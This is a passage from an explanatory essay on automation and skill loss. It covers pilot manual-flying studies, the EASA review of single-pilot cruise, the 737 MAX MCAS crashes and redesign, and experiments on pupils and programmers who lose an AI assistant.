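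The thinking skills needed for manual flying had held up much less well. When pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Almost all of them could still operate the radio equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what had to happen next. Casner called keeping track of these things "flat-out intellectual work" in an interview with Inside Science.

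The researchers also caused three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them:

| Fault | Pilots who noticed | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who identified the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
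| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning |

The airspeed fault resembles the one on Flight 447. Nearly every pilot identified it, but usually only after getting close to a stall. Half resolved it after at most two stall warnings, while the rest had between 4 and 13. Fourteen of the 16 reacted better than the Air France crew by lowering the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. By the time of this study, many airline pilots would have known about the crash.

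Pilots who let their minds wander more during the session made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test. Casner and colleagues suggest that automation most harms pilots who stop following the flight while the computer is flying. The correlations fit this explanation, but inattentive pilots might have had weaker skills anyway.

#### How far below the original baseline

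The study measured the pilots' current unaided performance but had no scores from before they used automation, so the size of any loss is unknown. Casner and colleagues infer a loss because every pilot's initial training had included considerable practice with radio navigation. They cite an older study, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), that tested pilots before and after four months without flying. Those pilots' hand-eye skills stayed largely intact, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

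Each pilot also flew the simulator more or less alone, because the copilot was part of the experiment and carried out requests but did not point out mistakes. A real colleague might have caught some of those mistakes. Earlier models of the 747 had a third crew member, the flight engineer, whom automation replaced on the 747-400. The original baseline for that aircraft was therefore the performance of three people with plenty of manual practice, which no test of individual pilots can reproduce.

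Pilots do not need to regain every skill they lose. Airliners carry more than one flight computer, so a crew will rarely have to navigate by beacons alone, and an airline could reasonably let that skill fade if the spare computer is dependable. Crews still need to be able to recognise a false instrument reading, because a spare computer that receives the same false data will be wrong too.

### Rules on manual flying

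The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to such concerns with both advice and requirements. In January 2013, it encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. A rule it issued later that year requires pilots to train in simulators on flying slowly by hand, handling the loss of reliable airspeed readings, and recovering from stalls and other upsets. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. In November 2022, the FAA published an advisory circular on flightpath management, which covers manual flying and monitoring automation. Circulars are guidance, so how much a pilot flies by hand still depends heavily on the airline and the pilot.

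The simulator rule covers the situation that the crew of Flight 447 failed to handle, but practising a failure may not prepare pilots for its variants. In Casner's survey, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. These seven did no better than the other pilots on the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which pilots learn to recognise without getting better at diagnosing unfamiliar ones. The tests took place before airlines had to follow the new rule, so they can't show whether the rule has helped. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, presumably unlike the Air France crew.

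There is little evidence on whether pilots practise enough. The survey suggests that they don't, at least for flying without any aids, but it is more than a decade old and covers 16 volunteers. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. Airlines could get that number from flight data recorders and compare it with simulator scores to work out how much practice their pilots need.

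More manual practice on passenger flights also has a downside. Casner's pilots held their altitude better with the autopilot, and Skitka's students did better overall with their aid. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply over the decades in which cockpits became more automated. Better engines, weather radar, collision warnings and training also contributed, so automation doesn't account for the whole improvement. But an airline that gave up autopilots to preserve manual skill would almost certainly make flying more dangerous. A reasonable aim is for pilots to keep enough skill for the rare takeover, with most of the practice in simulators and on quiet, clear-weather flights.

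### One pilot awake in the cruise

Manufacturers now propose "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly a large airliner alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. Only one pilot would then be there to take over from the autopilot. EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit, and *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results.

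#### The manufacturers' case

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. They would add systems to reduce the workload, detect an incapacitated pilot and keep the aircraft stable until the other pilot takes over. EASA agrees, in its description of the research, that new technology has made aircraft systems more resilient and supports pilots better.

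Pilots may already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes during a flight while a colleague flies alone. Longer breaks would give both pilots more chance to sleep, but Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether they would end up better rested. Airlines hope to need fewer pilots on long-haul flights. However, the researchers found no sign that regulators would relax the limits on duty time, and without that change they do not expect airlines to need fewer pilots.

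#### Why equivalent safety was not demonstrated

In the simulated version, one pilot was alone for 150 minutes, including the time the other needed to wake up and be briefed. That is longer than a healthy pilot goes between toilet breaks on average, which is a little over two hours. If the pilot at the controls can't wait, the only person available to take over may have just woken up.

People think less clearly after waking, and published research has found that this "sleep inertia" can last up to 35 minutes. The simulated procedure therefore barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this rule hard to follow, and several considered it unrealistic in an emergency, particularly for a captain. Flight 447 crashed less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically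 has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

The pilot who stays awake is also a risk. In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. An older simulation study found that a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect all its forms as well as a colleague can. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

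A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. According to the report, nobody has yet identified a technical or procedural substitute for this cross-checking.

The evidence that a second pilot catches errors is weaker than the evidence that one is needed in case the other is incapacitated. Two pilots failed to recognise the stall on Flight 447, and pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment. The researchers also found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest, although few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. It is easier to show that a sleeping pilot can't take over immediately than to measure how many errors an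 alert pilot would catch.

#### The burden of proof

EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research. It did not conclude that flying with one pilot in the cruise is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. But EASA required evidence that the new arrangement would be as safe as the old one, and it did not treat the lack of evidence of harm as a reason to approve it. EASA compared the new arrangement with two pilots in the cockpit as they fly today, and automation may already have changed those pilots' manual skills.

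The pilots' federation IFALPA went further in a paper for the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, arguing that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but can't compensate for removing one of the pilots. IFALPA represents people whose jobs are at stake, but its concerns about fatigue and incapacitation match those in the EASA study.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA called for further research and new technology before it considers single-pilot operations again. Its rulemaking will now focus on "smart cockpit" systems that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness in two-pilot aircraft. Manufacturers that later want to reduce the crew will first have to prove the safety benefit of these systems with data from normal two-pilot flights.

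## The Boeing 737 MAX and automation that acts on its own

The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 stopped affecting the aircraft when it disconnected. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, an automatic system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but its safety case also relied on a human taking over if something went wrong.

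### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail, and tilting it raises or lowers the nose. Pilots adjust it, or "trim" the aircraft, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. On the 737, they normally do this with electric switches on the control wheel, but they can also turn a trim wheel by hand. An indicator shows the stabiliser's position in units, each equal to one degree, from 0 (fully nose down) to about 17. Before the second accident flight, the crew set the stabiliser to 5.6 units for takeoff.

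The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). Boeing added MCAS to reduce this tendency by trimming the nose down, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted.

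The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall.

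This limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with their electric trim switches, but doing so also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from wherever the pilots had left it. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully retrim the aircraft each time. If a pilot pressed the switches only briefly between two full activations, the stabiliser could move from 5.6 units to about 0.6.

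Pulling back on the column didn't stop MCAS either. On other 737s, pulling back cuts off nose-down trim, but MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were, and it depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed they would readily notice the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column, and immediately counter the stabiliser movement with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the standard procedure, which involves flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor and then trimming by hand.

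The assessment allowed very little time for the pilot to respond. One of its scenarios was a three-second runaway, which Boeing judged to be as severe as one that continued until the pilot responded.

Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots got none of the other warnings that such a sensor causes. The scenarios also started with the aircraft in trim, whereas a second or third activation might start from wherever the previous one had left the stabiliser. Within these limits, the results were reassuring, as pilots could recover with the column alone, without the cutout switches.

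Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. That guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, but it gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

### The Lion Air crew that recovered

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly replaced left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight, which lasted about 96 minutes.

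The captain compared the cockpit displays, concluded that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit then warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. A few minutes later he turned it back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

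This flight shows that the cutout procedure could work, even for a crew that had never been trained on MCAS. But the crew did not react as quickly as Boeing had assumed, and they had a third pilot watching.

After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the control feel system. He did not mention the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. A maintenance engineer worked on the system that measures air pressure, and the aircraft left the next morning with the same faulty sensor.

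### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a different crew. The stick shaker started again, and MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were up. The crew extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

The captain countered the activations with long presses of the trim switch and kept the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, while the first officer looked for and read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. After more than five minutes, with the stabiliser at about 5.4 units, the captain asked the first officer to take over.

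| Seconds after the first officer took control | Trim input | Position afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 14 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 21 | MCAS for about 3 seconds, then first officer for 1 second | 2.9 |
| 25 | First officer, nose up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 33 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 42 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
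| 49 | MCAS, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

In these inputs, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it up for 8. By the end he was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds (42 kilograms). The flight recorder stopped 60 seconds after he took control. The captain had not diagnosed the problem and had kept the aircraft flying only by correcting the trim every 10 to 20 seconds, which the first officer could not continue to do.

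### Competing alerts

The faulty sensor also corrupted the speed and altitude readings on the captain's side. Besides the stick shaker and the heavy column, the crew had warnings that the readings on the two sides did not match. These pointed to several different checklists. The Lion Air crew chose the one for unreliable airspeed, which matched some of what they saw but did not include cutting off the trim motor.

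MCAS also behaved differently from the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognise. Whenever the captain used his trim switch, the stabiliser stopped moving, so for a few seconds he seemed to have fixed the problem. When the Indonesian investigators recreated the flight in a simulator, the repeated activations increased the crews' workload, and the crews struggled to get through the airspeed checklist.

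The NTSB compared these alerts with those on Flight 447, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the cause. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect how pilots respond. In September 2019, it made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most direct were to require Boeing and other makers of large airliners to reassess any hazard for which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of every alert that might accompany it. Manufacturers would then change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also called for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

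The Lion Air pilots had no training on MCAS, and Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told them how to respond quickly to its malfunctions (Euronews, 2019). Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing repeated nose-down trim caused by a faulty sensor. The FAA told pilots to move the trim switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines recorded the change to its flight manual in November 2018, so its pilots had information that the Lion Air crew lacked.

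### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds once the flaps were up. The captain trimmed briefly, MCAS activated again, and he countered it for nine seconds. The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the crew used them 38 seconds after the first activation. A third MCAS command then had no effect.

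The crew had stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was at 2.3 units, still far too nose-down. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, because it used the same motor as MCAS. The captain had stopped trimming just before the cutout, when the ground-proximity warnings ended, and could no longer finish the correction electrically.

Over the next two and a half minutes, the crew applied an average force of 94 pounds to the column. In control tests, the certification rules allow 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, and 10 pounds for a long time.

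#### Why the trim wheel was so hard to turn

The captain asked the first officer to try trimming by hand, and nine seconds later the first officer said it wasn't working. Air loads on the stabiliser increase roughly with the square of airspeed. The correct display showed 267 knots when MCAS first activated and about 367 knots at the end of the period with the motor off. That implies the load rose by almost 90%, since (367/267)² = 1.89.

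Pulling on the column also makes it harder to trim the nose up by hand, because it adds load by deflecting the elevator, the hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. Pilots can relieve that load by easing off the column, but then the nose drops, which is dangerous near the ground. The crew were about 1,500 feet above the airfield when they used the cutout switches.

The aircraft was so fast partly because its engines stayed near takeoff power for most of the flight. The faulty sensor had also disrupted the automatic throttle, which no longer received valid commands, and the crew got no explicit alert about this.

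Eventually someone in the cockpit restored power to the trim motor. The crew gave two short nose-up inputs. About five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The recordings ended 23 seconds after that activation began.

### The dispute over the causes

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and found problems with training and maintenance as well as the design. The first officer could not carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed or find the checklist promptly, a weakness his training records had already shown. The engineer had not completed a leak test that the maintenance procedure required.

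Design and maintenance problems made each other worse. Boeing intended all MAX aircraft to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator, and only about 20% of airlines had. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. According to KNKT, if the alert had worked, the captain on 28 October would most likely have reported it, and the maintenance procedure for that alert would have detected the bad sensor.

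The Ethiopian investigators gave only one probable cause, the repeated MCAS inputs triggered by the faulty sensor. The NTSB objected that the crew's handling of the emergency should also count as a cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the accident, but that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance played a greater role.

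This criticism has some basis. The aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed, and someone turned the trim motor back on, contrary to the FAA's directive. The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience, though the captain had more than 8,000. The crew would have had a much better chance if they had restored the trim electrically before using the cutout switches and had then controlled their speed.

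But pilot error does not justify Boeing's assumption. Three crews faced a faulty sensor followed by MCAS activation. Each responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment. When the NTSB announced its recommendations, it said it had not analysed the pilots' actions. It could show that the assumption was wrong without deciding how much the pilots were to blame. Some airline pilots will always be slower or less experienced, or have lost some manual-flying skill, and a safety assessment has to allow for them.

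Older 737s without MCAS also provide some evidence about the original baseline. Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 include 26 flights of these aircraft on which the stick shaker activated. Of these, 18 returned to the departure airport, three diverted and four continued to their destinations. The crew's decision on the remaining flight is unknown. A false stall warning could confuse the crew, but these aircraft had no MCAS to push the nose down in response.

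Only one of the three MAX flights with the sensor fault landed safely. The comparison is rough, because Boeing's list may leave out accidents and some of the warnings may have had other causes. Still, it suggests that ordinary crews can usually cope with a false stall warning when the aircraft isn't also pushing the nose down.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and Boeing changed MCAS in three main ways.

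| Original design | Failure in the accidents | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor | One false reading set it off | It activates only if both sensors agree |
| It could activate again after pilots countered it | The crews faced repeated nose-down trim | It activates only once in response to a false reading |
| Repeated activations could exceed what the column could counter | Pulling on the column could not hold the nose up | Pilots can always override its maximum movement with the column |

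Comparing the sensors should prevent most unwanted activations. When the two sensors disagree, the software can't always tell which is wrong, but it can leave MCAS off without knowing. The aircraft then loses some assistance at high angles of attack, but the stabiliser stays where the pilots put it.

If both sensors give the same false reading, comparing them won't catch the fault. The other two changes still limit the damage, even when nobody has detected the error. The limit on authority is especially valuable because pilots naturally pull back when the nose drops, and they can do so before they know what has gone wrong. The Simplex architecture also limits the authority of its advanced controller.

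Boeing also revised its manuals and pilot training. These measures help crews recognise a fault, but crews must still remember the right step under pressure. Boeing says the software changes will prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. The claim is strong, but it has a better basis than the original one because it depends less on the crew responding perfectly.

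### The worst-single-action test

The case suggests testing any system that takes actions by asking whether, after its worst single action, an ordinary user can return in the time available to a state where work can continue unassisted.

A "single action" has to include everything that one fault can cause before someone stops the system. If each activation counted separately, the original MCAS might pass, because the Lion Air captain recovered from about 20 in a row. But the fault kept triggering MCAS, and the crew eventually lost control. A system that makes many small changes can likewise do great damage, even if a user could easily reverse any one of them.

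The "ordinary user" is someone who would use the system in practice and does not know about the fault in advance. To test the original MCAS properly, Boeing would have had to simulate the bad sensor with all its alarms, put ordinary airline crews in the cockpit, and look at the slowest crews as well as the average.

The time available to correct a harmful action starts when the action begins, so it includes the time needed to notice and understand the problem. It can end well before the final damage. The Ethiopian crew had about three minutes between using the cutout switches and the crash, but they probably had much less time to trim by hand because the aircraft was accelerating.

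Finally, the user must be able to carry on after stopping the system. A pilot needs an aircraft that is roughly in trim, with MCAS inactive and enough height and control to keep flying. The Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS but did not reach that state. A designer should therefore check that the off switch does not also disable the tools people need to correct the problems the system caused.

A system that passes the test may fail it after an upgrade. When Boeing increased the authority of MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, it reassessed the hazard but kept the "major" rating, partly because earlier high-speed tests had seemed more demanding. It decided from engineering analysis that the three-second runaway at low speed needed no new test with pilots. Whenever designers give a system more authority, they should repeat the test with realistic faults, because the system's worst action may now be one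 that users can't undo.

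## Programmers and learners who lose their AI assistant

People who have used a chatbot may do worse once it is switched off than people who never had one, even though a chatbot is easier to switch off than MCAS and doesn't leave an aircraft out of trim. Researchers can test this by giving an assistant to a randomly chosen group, taking it away, and comparing that group with people who worked without it throughout. Several teams have done this with pupils and programmers, who are easier to experiment on than endoscopists or airline crews.

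### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with a prompt that contained the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

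An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the textbook group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot, which together yield these figures:

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores far more, and its users did about as well in the exam as pupils who had no chatbot. The margin of error allows for a loss of about three points, so GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented the harm but may not have prevented all of it.

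When the researchers gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, so pupils might have learned faulty methods from it. But they did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem it tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main cause was pupils using GPT Base as a "crutch", asking for answers they should have worked out.

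The practice scores also show how wrong help affected pupils while they still had the chatbot. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, its users scored an estimated 36 points higher than the textbook group. This advantage shrank as the error rate rose, and on problems where GPT Base always made a logical error, its users scored about 9 points lower. The 9-point figure is a rough estimate from a straight-line fit, but it suggests that GPT Base left pupils below the unassisted baseline when its help was wrong, as well as when it was missing.

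Pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers overestimated what they had learned. An organisation that asks its staff whether they could manage without AI may get equally unreliable answers.

Other ways of using a chatbot have not harmed learning. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) replaced traditional homework with GPT-4 sessions for some pupils in four high-school classes. These pupils learned at least as much as those who did traditional homework, and one group learned significantly more.

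### Fractions, reading and giving up

People who lose an assistant may also try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, 354 people in the United States worked through 15 fraction problems online. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

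The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows results for the last three problems, after the AI was removed.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
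| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, leaving a stronger control group on average. In the second experiment, the researchers used an unaided pretest to exclude people instead. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. For reading, both differences were significant. The evidence that people did worse is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they gave up more often.

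How people used the AI seems to matter, but they chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, who never had the AI and solved 77%. Those who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%. Not using the AI can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

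These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so hardly anyone can have forgotten how to do fractions. The control group had just practised on the earlier problems while many in the AI group were copying answers, which probably explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Professionals who are paid to finish a job may be slower to give up than volunteers who lose nothing by skipping a question.

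### Programmers learning a new library

In a trial at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

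The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Anthropic, the AI group scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Programmers who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

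The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
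| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People in the first three groups learned about as much as those without AI, or more. The groups are tiny and, as with the fractions, nobody assigned people to them, so the table suggests which habits to test but can't show that they preserve learning. The seven people who asked only about concepts are the most interesting because they ran into many errors and resolved them on their own.

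The gap between the AI users and the others was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes with Trio and had to correct them, which was probably good practice. Weak debugging skills are worrying because people need them most when AI-written code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require fewer questions from the user than the chat assistant in their trial. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

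### Skill never acquired and skill lost

All three sets of experiments mainly show what people fail to learn. The Turkish pupils were studying for an exam, and the programmers were new to Trio. Even the adults doing fractions may have fallen behind mostly because the control group got more practice. None of the experiments followed experts for years to see whether they forgot what they once knew. The closest evidence of such forgetting is still the Polish study of experienced endoscopists, which had no comparison group of endoscopists who hadn't been exposed to AI.

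An expert's baseline is their own performance before they used AI. Learners have no such baseline, so they have to be compared with similar people who learned without it. A company could find that none of its existing programmers had got worse, even though new recruits were less able to work alone than earlier recruits had been. As its experienced staff left, the company would become less able to work without AI. Bainbridge warned of the same problem in automated plants.

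Nobody has shown that this is happening on a large scale. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use show what people do with it but not what they can do alone, while controlled experiments measure ability in much narrower settings. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to tests they take without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints or feedback.

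Practising engineers' work has changed in ways that could erode their skills. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that they read documentation and review colleagues' code less often when they use AI. On average, they reported only small differences in how much they write, refactor and fix code. These are their own impressions. Reading less documentation may be harmless while the AI is available, but in an outage they would have to find the information themselves again.

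### Experienced developers with and without AI

The best-known trial of experienced developers measured their speed, not their skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran it from February to June 2025 with 16 open-source developers working on their own projects. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to make them faster. They overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points, which means they believed it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

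For these developers, losing the AI in early 2025 would have saved time on average. That result is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had become far more capable in the months after the trial, and that it had become much harder to believe they would slow developers down.

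METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original group 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR does not trust these figures, because a growing number of developers did not want to take part if they had to do half their work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

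Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to complete those assigned to "no AI", and one developer completed none of them. In the first trial, the participant quoted above had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

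### Why the unassisted baseline is hard to measure

Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take four hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI would halve the total time, from 72 hours to 36. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the remaining eight take 32 hours either way, and the trial finds no benefit.

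This means METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up work are probably too low. An employer who used them to plan for outages would underestimate the disruption, because the trial is missing the tasks on which developers most depend on AI.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only current unaided performance. If the gap between work with and without AI widened, it could be because the AI had improved, people had got worse, or both.

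Refusing to work without AI also doesn't mean being unable to. One of METR's developers compared doing too much work "the old fashioned way" to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and people used to Uber can usually still walk. But if the developers who depend most on AI stay out of every trial, researchers can't find out how many of them could still do the work without it.

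People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. In early versions of the Anthropic trial, 35% of the "no AI" group used it, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Without the recordings, a trial would count some AI-assisted work as unaided.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more developers to work without AI for a time. Researchers could also set a fixed task, so that participants can't hold back tasks they dread. Or they could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks but would probably drive away more developers who don't want to give up AI.

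### Newer estimates

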